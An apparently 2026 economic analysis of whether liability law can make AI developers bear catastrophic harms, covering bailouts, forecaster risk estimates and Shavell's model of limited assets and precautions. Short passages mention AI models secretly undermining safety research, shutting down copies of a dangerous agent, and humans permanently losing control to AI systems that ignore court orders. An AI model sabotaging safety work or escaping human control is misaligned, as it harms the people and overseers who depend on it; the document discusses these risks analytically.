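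The resolution is nonbinding (Luckey 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). Democrats won the House a few days later, so the idea will have more support in January. Senator Adam Schiff made a similar argument in November in *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff 2026). Unlike most critics of a bailout, he includes liability for damage done by AI agents among the risks that companies should bear themselves.

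### Are AI developers too important to fail?

Schiff and Casar oppose a rescue, but their figures help explain why a government might attempt one. Schiff expects nearly $1 trillion of investment in AI this year and writes that banks, insurers and pension funds are financing much of it. Casar puts the combined value of ten or fewer AI-related companies at more than $27 trillion, over 80 percent of a year's US output. According to Storyboard18, Friar had also suggested that the government saw AI as a national strategic asset. If Trout is right that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse help, a nonbinding resolution would not make such a promise credible.

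The best argument against governments paying is Sacks's point that customers could switch to another developer. Casar's $27 trillion also includes giant companies that would survive the failure of one developer. And a company whose model had killed a million people would be far less popular than a bank that had made bad loans. But Sacks was thinking of a single business failure. After a catastrophe, governments might restrict all the leading models and investors might abandon the whole industry, so that all five companies needed money at once.

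A government would probably try to keep important AI services running, particularly if hospitals or the armed forces depended on them. It could do that without saving the shareholders. The US government put about $50 billion into rescuing General Motors, which went bankrupt in 2009. The factories kept making cars, but the old shareholders got nothing. The new company formed in the rescue also didn't take on the claims of people hurt in earlier accidents, who had to share what remained of the old company with its other creditors.

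After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan's government kept the plant's owner, Tepco, in business so that it could supply electricity and compensate victims. Tepco's banks did not have to forgive their loans. Its shareholders kept their shares, but the shares lost more than 90 percent of their value within three months.

Airline shareholders did much better during the pandemic. In three rounds in 2020 and 2021, Congress provided about $54 billion to keep airline workers on the payroll. The airlines had to repay only part of the money, and the government got the right to buy only a small stake in them. But nobody blamed the airlines for the virus, so a developer that had caused a catastrophe should expect treatment closer to Tepco's.

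Protecting creditors would also affect safety, though less directly. Lenders who expect the government to repay them have little reason to check whether a developer is careful, or to charge careless developers higher interest. Victims are creditors too, but paying all of them in full would cost $5 trillion in scenario C. A government might well leave their claims with the old company, as the US government did with General Motors.

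The owners' incentives depend mostly on how much they expect to keep after a disaster. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would wipe out its shareholders. Their average loss is $1 billion a year, so a safeguard that halves the chance is worth $500 million a year to them. If they expect a rescue to leave them with 30 percent of their value, they would lose only $700 billion in a disaster, and the same safeguard is worth $350 million a year to them. They would no longer want to pay $400 million a year for it, although it would prevent just as much harm.

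Few shareholders could be sure of such a rescue. If they thought it had a 50 percent chance of happening, their expected loss would fall by 15 percent instead of 30 percent, and the safeguard would be worth $425 million to them, just enough to justify its cost.

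## What share of expected harm would liability miss?

Liability would miss most of the expected harm from AI unless catastrophes are extremely unlikely. If scenarios A, B and C have yearly probabilities of 1 percent, 0.3 percent and 0.05 percent, a developer that could pay $200 billion would leave 79 percent of the expected harm unpaid. Including scenario D, at 0.01 percent a year, raises the figure to 99 percent. Forecasters' estimates of the chance of the worst outcomes differ by a factor of nearly 200, but even the estimate from a group of skeptics implies that liability would miss more than 90 percent of the expected harm.

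### The calculation

Liability would miss the fraction of expected harm above the payment ceiling. The next table applies the two ceilings, $200 billion and $1.5 trillion, to the four scenarios, using round probabilities for illustration.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Damages | Expected harm per year | Unpaid with $200 billion | Unpaid with $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | $10 billion | $0.10 billion | $0 | $0 |
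| B | 0.3% | $150 billion | $0.45 billion | $0 | $0 |
| C | 0.05% | $5 trillion | $2.50 billion | $2.40 billion | $1.75 billion |
| D | 0.01% | $500 trillion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |

Scenarios A to C add up to $3.05 billion of expected harm a year. The developer could pay for A and B in full, so the whole shortfall comes from C. With the lower ceiling, $4.8 trillion of C would go unpaid, and a 1 in 2,000 chance of that is worth $2.4 billion a year:

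missed share = $2.4 billion ÷ $3.05 billion = 79 percent.

With the upper ceiling, liability would miss $1.75 billion of the $3.05 billion in expected harm, or 57 percent. Having seven and a half times as much money to pay damages would therefore reduce the missed share by only about a quarter.

Another $20 billion of insurance coverage would lower the share of expected harm that liability would miss only slightly, from 78.7 percent to 78.4 percent. Competing creditors would have a larger effect. If computing suppliers claimed $680 billion in a bankruptcy, the missed share would rise to 90 percent.

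Adding D brings total expected harm to $53.05 billion a year. Liability would then miss 99 percent of that harm with the lower ceiling and 97.5 percent with the upper one. D has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year but accounts for 94 percent of the expected harm.

### Harms after which no court could act

These figures assume that victims collect nothing in scenario D, which is probably too pessimistic. Collecting damages requires a working court, someone entitled to sue and a defendant whose assets still have value, and all three could survive the deaths of 100 million people. Courts kept operating through the 1918 flu, which killed perhaps 50 million people, a larger share of the world's population than 100 million would be today.

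The assumption barely changes the missed share. Even if victims of D collected the full $1.5 trillion, they would get 0.3 percent of what the developer owed, and the missed share would be 97.3 percent instead of 97.5 percent.

No damages could be collected after human extinction. The same is true if people survive but permanently lose control to AI systems, since a court order would then have no effect unless those systems obeyed it. In both cases, all of the harm would go uncompensated whether the developer had $1,000 or $100 trillion.

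A developer with more money could pay for some of the harm in C but almost none of the harm in D, so it helps to calculate the missed share both with and without D.

### Which probabilities matter

Multiplying every probability by the same number does not change the missed share. If all four scenarios were a tenth as likely, expected harm would fall by 90 percent, but liability would miss the same share of it. For the same reason, forecasts about the whole AI industry also work for estimating a single company's missed share. If five identical developers split the risk equally, each has a fifth of every probability and the same missed share as the industry.

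The share of expected harm that liability would miss depends on how likely the large harms are compared with the small ones. The next table shows how that share changes when one probability is varied at a time, for scenarios A to C and a $200 billion ceiling. Before any changes, the share is 79 percent.

| Scenario changed | Missed share if it is ten times less likely | Missed share if it is ten times more likely |
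|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 61% |
| B | 91% | 34% |
| C | 30% | 94% |

The share of expected harm that liability would miss depends least on the probability of A, which adds little expected harm, and heavily on the probability of C. If the chance of C is 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 2,000, and D is impossible, liability would cover most of the expected harm, and Weil would be wrong that most of it can't be compensated.

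But D can change the answer even if it is unlikely. If A to C keep their original probabilities and D has a one-in-a-million chance each year, liability would miss 82 percent of the expected harm from all four scenarios. If the chance of D exceeds about 1 in 160,000 a year, D contributes more expected harm than the other three combined.

The missed share also depends heavily on the value that courts put on a death. For A to C, it is 92 percent at the official $14.2 million per death and 38 percent at $1 million.

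### What if harms can be any size?

Four scenarios only crudely represent all the accidents that could happen. A more general approach assumes that losses follow a power law, which means that the chance of exceeding a given loss falls by the same factor each time the loss gets ten times larger. A number called the tail index, *a*, determines how quickly it falls. Among accidents that cost more than $1 billion, the chance that one costs more than *x* billion dollars is *x* to the power −*a*. A loss ten times larger is about 32 times less likely if *a* is 1.5, but only about 13 times less likely if *a* is 1.1.

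The average loss under this rule is *a* ÷ (*a* − 1) billion dollars. With a ceiling of *C* billion dollars, the average amount above the ceiling is *C* to the power (1 − *a*), divided by (*a* − 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives

missed share = (1 ÷ *a*) × ($1 billion ÷ ceiling)^(*a* − 1).

| Tail index | Missed share with $200 billion | Missed share with $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
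| 1.5 | 5% | 2% |
| 1.1 | 54% | 44% |

The formula works only if the tail index, *a*, is greater than 1, because otherwise the average loss is infinite. It also includes impossibly large losses. If every loss above $500 trillion counts as $500 trillion, the figures for a tail index of 1.1 drop to 38 percent and 26 percent.

AI developers have been getting richer quickly, but how much this reduces the share of expected harm that liability misses depends on the tail index. At an index of 1.5, a company has to become four times richer to halve that share, and at 1.1 it has to become 1,024 times richer. For a company starting with $200 billion, the latter would take about $205 trillion, well over a year of world output.

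Companies also tend to get richer by selling more capable models, and those models might make very large accidents more likely relative to small ones. If the ceiling on what a company could pay rose from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion while the tail index fell from 1.5 to 1.1, the share of expected harm that liability misses would still rise from 5 percent to 44 percent.

Nobody knows the tail index for AI accidents, but US weather disasters give a rough comparison. The 453 disasters on Climate Central's list cost about $7 billion each on average, which matches a power law with a tail index of about 1.17. With that index and a $200 billion ceiling, liability would miss roughly 35 percent of expected harm. The costliest disaster on record, Hurricane Katrina, did almost exactly $200 billion of damage, so all of that 35 percent comes from hypothetical disasters costlier than any on record.

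The illustrative probabilities for A to D fall much more slowly than this. Scenario C costs 33 times as much as B but is only one-sixth as likely, which corresponds to a tail index of about 0.5. The 79 percent figure therefore depends on the assumption that AI is much more prone to extreme losses than weather is. That assumption is plausible because a virus or a piece of software can spread around the world, unlike a hurricane.

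### What forecasters think

Most published estimates cover several decades, so they need converting before anyone can compare them with the table. If the danger is the same every year and the total probability over *n* years is *P*, then

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1 ÷ *n*).

For example, a 5 percent chance over 100 years averages about 0.05 percent a year. If most of the danger comes in the next 20 years, the yearly chance is higher during that time and lower afterwards.

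*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. The 1,321 who estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

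That question had no deadline, so the answers can't strictly be converted to a yearly risk. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4 percent for a version that asked about the next 100 years. Adding the deadline barely lowered the mean, which suggests that the researchers expected most of the danger within a century. Spread over 100 years, the mean is about 0.16 percent a year and the median about 0.05 percent.

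The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions about long-term risks, has put similar questions to several panels. These usually include superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the institute's 2022 tournament for superforecasters and experts on global risks. One question was about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 12 percent chance of this by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.1 percent. The experts' median for extinction caused by AI was about 3 percent.

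The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group's estimate moved much toward the other's during the project.

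The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and a 2 percent chance if progress is slow. The panel also considered a far smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

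| Who answered | Harm | Stated probability | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years | 14.4% | 0.16% |
| Worried experts, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.29% |
| Skeptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.0016% |
| Experts, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 12% | 0.16% |
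| Superforecasters, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 2.1% | 0.03% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 10% | 0.14% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 2% | 0.03% |
| Experts, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 3.9% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 70% | 4.8% |

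Ten percent of humanity is more than 800 million people, over eight times as many as die in scenario D. Yet all but one of the estimates for the largest harms are above the 0.01 percent a year assumed for D. The exception is the skeptics' estimate of 0.0016 percent, or about 1 in 64,000.

The last two rows are harder to use because an event could meet their threshold by causing either 50 deaths, as a bad plane crash could, or $100 billion of damage. At $5 million per death, 50 deaths come to $250 million, which is 400 times less than $100 billion. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, much like scenarios A and B, but we cannot tell from their answers how likely they think $100 billion of damage is.

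### How much the disagreement matters

The worried experts' yearly figure is nearly 200 times the skeptics'. The next table uses different estimates for the probability of scenario D and keeps the original probabilities for A to C. Valuing the damages from an existential catastrophe at $500 trillion is conservative, because at $5 million per death, the deaths of everyone alive would come to more than $40,000 trillion.

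| Chance of D per year | Expected harm per year, A to D | Missed share with $200 billion | Missed share with $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | 79% | 57% |
| 0.0016% (skeptics) | $11 billion | 94% | 88% |
| 0.01% (illustrative) | $53 billion | 99% | 97.5% |
| 0.14% (experts, rapid progress) | $703 billion | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.29% (worried experts) | $1.5 trillion | Over 99% | Over 99% |

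The two sides disagree enormously about how much harm to expect, but much less about what share of it liability would miss. A skeptic who accepts the other probabilities should still conclude that a developer could pay for only a small part of the expected harm.

There are reasons to distrust all of these numbers. One is that people who attend events about AI risk are not typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used a question adapted from the 2023 survey and found that the median answer before the talk at one such event, at Harvard, was in the range of 40 to 60 percent. Prominent individuals disagree even more than groups do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

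People inside AI companies also give high estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. In September 2026, one of Anthropic's leading researchers put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance*). Neither estimate specifies a time period, so neither can be converted to an annual probability.

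Critics of the 2023 survey complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that attention to speculative disasters distracts from the harm AI already does. The survey's leader replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had made the method look weaker than it is. Even if the sampling was excellent, expertise in building AI doesn't make researchers good at predicting disasters. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models, but their answers don't help much because the models learned from what people had already written.

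The 2026 panel's answers depend on what "slow" and "rapid" mean. A critic of an earlier round argued in *A major flaw* (2025) that even the slowest scenario described something close to human-level AI. If so, the 2 percent figure doesn't cover a world in which AI stalls. The complaint matters less now that AI has progressed so fast.

### Smaller epidemics

Forecasts about epidemics cover the gap between scenarios B and C. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the chance at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The median forecast fell to 0.4 percent if the models also had better safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA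 were screened.

The increase from 0.3 to 1.5 percent is 24 times the illustrative probability of C. At $5 million per death, 100,000 deaths come to $500 billion, and a developer with $200 billion could pay 40 percent of that. With an epidemic of this size added to scenarios A to C at a probability of 1.2 percent a year, liability would miss 66 percent of the expected harm under the lower ceiling and 19 percent under the upper one. A richer developer could therefore cover much more of the expected harm if most of it came from epidemics of this size. Some epidemics would be larger, though, and one that killed ten times as many people would cost as much as C.

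### What Anthropic and METR estimate

The estimates most specific to an actual developer don't contain usable probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, examines whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe, for example by secretly undermining safety research. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

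The report comes close to providing the quantity needed here. It defines total expected catastrophic harm and splits it by type of misalignment, meaning the ways a model might pursue goals its developer did not intend. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report multiplies three factors for each type, but the report grades those factors in words. If all three are "low", their product is 1 in 1,000 when low means 1 in 10, but 1 in 1,000,000 when low means 1 in 100.

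METR, an organization that evaluates the dangers of AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it asked for only minor changes.

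A second review in November covered the danger of AI systems speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for models as of July 15, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

This doesn't contradict the surveys, because Anthropic and METR were judging one company's existing models, while the forecasters were judging all the AI systems that anyone might build this century. A low risk today is compatible with a 10 percent risk by 2100, particularly if today's risk is low mainly because current models aren't capable enough.

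### Are the probabilities too uncertain to use?

The main objection to calculating a missed share is that nobody knows these probabilities. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra says the science of losing control of AI is still in its early stages. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. If she is right, a yearly probability for scenario D is little more than a guess, and "79 percent" sounds far more precise than the evidence allows.

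She is probably right, and it would be a mistake to set a fine or an insurance premium from these figures. But the calculation does help show which guesses matter. Tenfold errors about scenario A change the missed share for A to C by less than 20 percentage points. Tenfold errors about C can put that share anywhere from 30 to 94 percent, and including D can make everything else almost irrelevant. Better data on billion-dollar accidents, which will arrive first, would therefore help very little unless it also showed how quickly the odds fall as accidents get larger.

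Ordinary liability would cover most of the expected harm only if the worst outcomes were very unlikely. With a $200 billion ceiling and the same figures for A and B, even if C is ten times less likely than the illustration assumes, the chance of D must be less than about 1 in 1.6 million a year. Some people do think the worst outcomes are that unlikely. In the 2022 tournament, at least 5% of participants put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at one in a million or less, although 100 million deaths is a much lower threshold than extinction.

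## How far does a limit on payment weaken precautions?

A developer with only $200 billion to lose has much too little reason to prevent a $5 trillion accident. In a standard economic model with illustrative numbers, the best level of spending on precautions is $3.9 billion a year. This developer would spend $0.7 billion, making the accident 25 times as likely as it would be at the best level. With $1.5 trillion to lose, it would spend $2.7 billion, making the accident 3.3 times as likely as at the best level. The limit on payment most weakens precautions that would make a catastrophe smaller without preventing it, because a company that goes bankrupt either way gains nothing from them.

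### Shavell's model

The model comes from Shavell's 1986 paper and begins with what would be best for everyone. Precautions cost money and so do accidents, so the best level of care is the one that makes their combined cost as small as possible:

total cost = *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

Here *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *L* is the harm. Under strict liability, a company that can pay for all the harm it causes faces exactly this cost, so it will choose the best level of spending on care out of self-interest. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Shavell credits this result to a 1973 paper by J. P. Brown.

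Now suppose the company's payment is capped at *A*, which is less than *L*. It loses only *A* in an accident, so it minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *A* instead. Economists can call this truncated liability, because the payment stops growing once the harm reaches the cap.

To put numbers on this, suppose the accident is scenario C, with $5 trillion of damages, and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year if the developer takes no precautions. Each extra $1 billion a year of care removes 63 percent of the remaining risk:

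*p*(*x*) = 1% × *e*^(−*x*), with *x* in billions of dollars and *e* about 2.718.

Without precautions, the expected harm is $50 billion a year. The first $1 billion spent on care removes about $32 billion of that, but the fifth removes only $0.6 billion. The best amount to spend is $3.9 billion, the natural logarithm of 1 percent of *L*, because at that point one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A company with a limit on what it can pay does the same calculation with *A* in place of *L*.

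| What the developer could lose | Care per year | Chance of accident per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | None | 1% | $50 billion |
| $200 billion | $0.7 billion | 0.5% | $25 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $2.7 billion | 0.07% | $3.3 billion |
| $5 trillion | $3.9 billion | 0.02% | $1 billion |

In this example, the remaining risk is *L* ÷ *A* times the best level. That is 25 times the best level if *A* is $200 billion and 3.3 times if *A* is $1.5 trillion.

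The developer with $200 billion has no financial reason to spend more on care. Another $3.2 billion a year would reduce its own expected loss by less than $1 billion, although it would reduce the expected harm by $24 billion. A developer with $100 billion or less would spend nothing, because even the first dollar of care would save it no more than a dollar. Shavell proves more generally that under strict liability, injurers with assets below a certain level take no care, and above that level they take more care the more assets they have.

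Developers would take even less care if they thought victims might fail to prove whose AI was responsible. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) shows that in Shavell's model this adds to the effect of limited assets. If victims could prove their case only half the time, a developer with $200 billion would act as if it had $100 billion, and would spend nothing on precautions.

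Nobody knows how the chance of an AI catastrophe responds to spending, so the curve in this example is a guess. The gap would be smaller if precautions ran into diminishing returns sooner. Suppose the chance were 1% ÷ (1 + *x*), so that the first $1 billion halves it and the next $2 billion halves it again. A developer with $200 billion would then leave the risk at 5 times the best level, and one with $1.5 trillion would leave it at 1.8 times that level.

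### Why negligence works differently

Suppose instead that the rule is negligence, and a court requires the best level of care, which costs $3.9 billion a year. A developer can comply and be free from all liability, or it can choose its own level of care and risk paying damages. In this example, expected damages are $1 billion a year at the level each developer would choose. Ignoring the standard would therefore cost $1.7 billion a year in care and expected damages for a developer with $200 billion, and $3.7 billion for one with $1.5 trillion. Both amounts are less than the cost of complying, so neither developer would comply.

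Complying becomes cheaper once *A* reaches *L* ÷ *e*, or about $1.84 trillion. A developer with that much would take full care under negligence but would spend only $2.9 billion on care under strict liability. Shavell explains that negligence gives a sharper incentive because taking the required care removes liability altogether, while under strict liability more care only makes a payment less likely.

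Courts can sometimes get companies to take more care by setting a lower standard. *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2004) works through an example with the same kind of curve and finds that the best standard for a company that can't pay in full may be below the ideal one. With the numbers used here, a developer will meet any standard that requires it to spend up to $1 billion more than it would have spent anyway. A court could therefore get $1.7 billion of care from the developer with $200 billion, which would reduce the remaining risk from 25 times the best level to about 9 times. It could get $3.7 billion of care from the developer with $1.5 trillion, which would reduce the risk to 1.2 times the best level. Ganuza and Gomez acknowledge that this fails if companies can manipulate their assets, since a company could get a lower standard by keeping less money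 in the business that takes the risks.

All of this depends on the court being able to set the right standard of care. As Shavell points out in a 2005 survey, a court applying strict liability needs to know only how large the harm was. Under negligence, it also has to work out the best level of care, which means knowing how precautions affect the risk, and then find out how much care the company took. It can't require precautions it can't observe. A court judging an AI developer would have to decide how much testing, security and monitoring would have been enough for a technology that changes every few months.

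Negligence could work worse than strict liability if the court sets the wrong standard. Suppose the court requires only $1 billion a year because that is what other developers spend. A developer with $1.5 trillion would then spend $1 billion, although strict liability would have led it to spend $2.7 billion. The accident would be about 18 times as likely as it should be. Weil's reading of current US law is that customary tests would probably be enough, which suggests that courts would require too little. A standard that is much too high also fails. Even a developer that could pay the full $5 trillion would ignore a requirement to spend more than $4.9 billion, because choosing its own precautions and paying for any accident would cost it less.

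Another weakness, identified by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, is that a careless company can argue the accident would have happened even if it had been careful. If courts accept this defense whenever it is true, the company pays only for the extra accidents its carelessness caused, and in Shavell's model its spending on care falls back to the strict liability level. For a developer with $2 trillion, ignoring the standard would normally cost $4.0 billion a year, so it would rather comply for $3.9 billion. With the defense, ignoring the standard would cost only $3.6 billion, so the developer would cut its spending on care to $3.0 billion.

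But the defense works only if someone can tell which accidents proper care would have prevented, and that would be very hard after an AI catastrophe. A court that asked only whether carelessness was the more likely cause would reject the defense in this case, because carelessness would cause 60 percent of the careless developer's accidents.

### Which precautions suffer most

Some precautions make an accident less likely, and others limit the damage if one happens. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) gives the example of a ship, where navigation equipment helps prevent a wreck and lifeboats save people if there is one. For an AI developer, refusing requests for help with a weapon is like the navigation equipment. A system that quickly finds and shuts down every copy of a dangerous agent is more like the lifeboats.

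A limit on payment can remove any financial reason to take precautions that make an accident less harmful. Suppose a shutdown system would reduce an accident's harm from $5 trillion to $500 billion. A developer with $200 billion would lose all of it either way, so it gains nothing financially from the system, even though the system would prevent $4.5 trillion in harm.

Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest illustrate the contrast with an injurer who has assets of 100 and a 10 percent chance of causing a harm of 120. Carelessness that doubles the harm to 240 leaves the injurer's expected payment at 10, while carelessness that doubles the probability raises it to 20. The expected harm rises from 12 to 24 in both cases, but the injurer bears some of the increase only in the second.

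When a precaution affects only the size of the harm, a company that reduces the harm enough to be able to pay for it will take the best level of care, because it then pays for all the harm that remains. Otherwise it will take no such precautions.

A company can also spend too much on preventing accidents because it neglects ways to limit their harm. Suppose a better shutdown system costs $0.5 billion a year and would keep the harm from an accident to $150 billion. The best choice would be to buy the system and spend another $0.4 billion a year on prevention, which would bring the expected harm down to $1 billion a year. But a developer with only $200 billion would face a total annual cost, including expected damages, of $1.9 billion with the system and $1.7 billion without it. It therefore skips the system and spends $0.7 billion on prevention, more than would be best with the system. An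 outsider who looked only at the prevention budget might think the developer unusually careful, but the expected harm is $25 billion a year.

In this example, a somewhat richer developer would behave completely differently. With $250 billion to lose, it would buy the system.

Many precautions protect against small accidents as well as large ones. Stronger security might stop both a thief who wants to sell a model and a terrorist who wants to misuse it. A developer therefore has a reason to pay for such precautions even if it ignores most of the harm from the largest accidents.

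Suppose that without precautions, scenarios A, B and C have yearly chances of 20 percent, 6 percent and 1 percent, and that spending on care reduces all three by the same proportion. The expected harm without precautions is $61 billion a year. A developer with $200 billion would expect to pay $13 billion of that, including $11 billion for A and B. It would spend $2.6 billion a year on care, nearly four times what it would spend if only C could happen. The best level of spending is $4.1 billion. The remaining risk would be 4.7 times what it would be with the best level of spending, compared with 25 times if only C could happen. A developer with $1.5 trillion would spend $3.3 billion, and the remaining risk would be 2.3 times what it would be with the best level of spending.

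The relative odds of A, B and C here are the same as those that gave a missed share of 79 percent, so the developer bears only 21 cents of each dollar of expected harm. It will therefore leave about 1 ÷ 0.21, or 4.7, times as much expected harm as it would if it bore the full dollar.

A limit on payment weakens the incentive most for precautions that prevent only the worst outcomes. Removing instructions for engineering viruses from a model's training data, for example, might prevent a pandemic but would do little to prevent hospital outages or payroll failures. The limit therefore affects which precautions a developer takes as well as how much it spends. A developer that based its safety budget on what it could lose would favor preventing common accidents over preventing rare, enormous ones.

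### The decision to build or release

Besides choosing how much care to take, a developer decides whether to build a model, whether to release it and how widely. These decisions also affect the risk. Economists call them the level of activity, and Shavell shows that a payment ceiling distorts them too.

In the example, a developer with $200 billion counts the cost of running the model for a year as $1.7 billion, which is $0.7 billion for precautions plus $1 billion in expected damages. It will go ahead if the model earns more than that. But the real cost is $25.7 billion, because those precautions still leave $25 billion of expected harm. Even with the best precautions, the model would have to be worth $4.9 billion a year to justify its risks.

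A model's profits understate its value, since customers often gain more than they pay and other people may benefit too. Trout argues that these wider benefits are a reason to keep insurance for AI developers affordable. A model that earns $2 billion may still be worth releasing, but only if the benefits to everyone else are at least $23.7 billion a year, and the developer has no financial reason to check whether they are.

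Negligence law poorly controls the decision to release a model, even when the company can pay in full. A careful developer owes nothing for accidents that happen anyway, so it counts only its $3.9 billion of spending and ignores the remaining $1 billion of expected harm. As a result, it will release some models that do more harm than good. Courts could in theory fix this by ruling that the release itself was negligent, but they mostly judge how carefully someone acted, partly because they would struggle to decide how much of an activity is worthwhile.

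Strict liability is therefore better at discouraging releases that aren't worth the risk, while negligence can make a company take more care when it can't quite pay the full damages. Neither rule would do much in scenario C if the developer had only $200 billion and the court insisted on the ideal standard. The developer would ignore the standard and make the same choices under both rules.

### When companies take more care than the model predicts

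Shavell assumes that taking care doesn't use up the money a victim could collect. That is reasonable for a driver who watches the road, but a company pays for precautions out of the same funds as damages. If it later goes bankrupt, it would have lost the money it spent on care anyway. Victims in effect pay for part of that care, which makes it cheaper for the company. Taking this into account, the company minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × (*A* − *x*). The economist T. Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that such a company might even take too much care.

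This hardly matters when accidents are rare, because the company gets its discount only if the accident happens. In the example, the developer with $200 billion would raise its spending of $693 million by about $1.5 million. Shavell's survey says that excessive care does not arise when an accident is unlikely. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest are strictly right that it can, but in this example it would arise only for a developer with slightly more than $5 trillion, which would overspend by about $200,000 on a budget of $3.9 billion.

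Paying for care from limited funds can also reduce care, because a company can't spend more than it has. Moonshot's $1.4 billion of cash at the end of 2025 would not have covered half a year of the best level of care.

Owners who particularly dislike large losses will also take more care. Suppose the owners of the $200 billion developer treat losing everything as a $400 billion loss. They would spend $1.4 billion a year on precautions instead of $0.7 billion, and the remaining risk would be 12.5 times the best level. To reach the best level, they would have to treat the loss as 25 times larger than it is. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company might do that, but a pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies is less likely to. Trout treats firms as typically neutral toward risk.

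### Would shareholders, executives and customers demand more care?

If a catastrophe makes a company's shares worthless, the shareholders lose its full market value, even if most of that value vanishes before victims can claim it. So Anthropic's market value, $1.9 trillion at the end of November 2026, is arguably a better measure of deterrence than its cash. In the example, a developer with that much to lose would spend $2.9 billion a year on care, and the remaining risk would be 2.6 times the best level. If the developer had $3.8 trillion to lose, as much as Alphabet was worth at the end of 2025, the remaining risk would be 1.3 times the best level.

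This is the best reason to think the $200 billion figure exaggerates the problem, at least for the most valuable companies and for harms the size of scenario C. The reason is much weaker for scenario D, because a developer with $1.5 trillion to lose would still leave the risk of a $500 trillion harm 333 times too high.

Shareholders might also expect to keep some of their money. PG&E's owners lost most, but not all, of their investment after the 2018 fire, and a government rescue could protect a developer's owners too.

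Under a negligence rule, a company with $1.84 trillion takes full care because a careful company escapes the loss. Fear of losing the business does not add to this advantage if customers would leave and governments would ban the model however careful the developer had been. Good care would then save the shareholders from damages but not from ruin, so they would have only the weaker incentive of strict liability, with the company's market value as the most they could lose.

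A high market value can also tempt a company to take risks, because much of that value depends on staying ahead of competitors. Trout argues that this race for market share distorts safety decisions. Suppose that every $1 billion of precautions also delays a release and costs the developer $4 billion in sales, which go to a competitor. Society loses little when those sales move, but precautions now cost the developer five times as much. With $1.5 trillion to lose, it would spend $1.1 billion a year on precautions instead of $2.7 billion, and the remaining risk would be about 17 times the best level.

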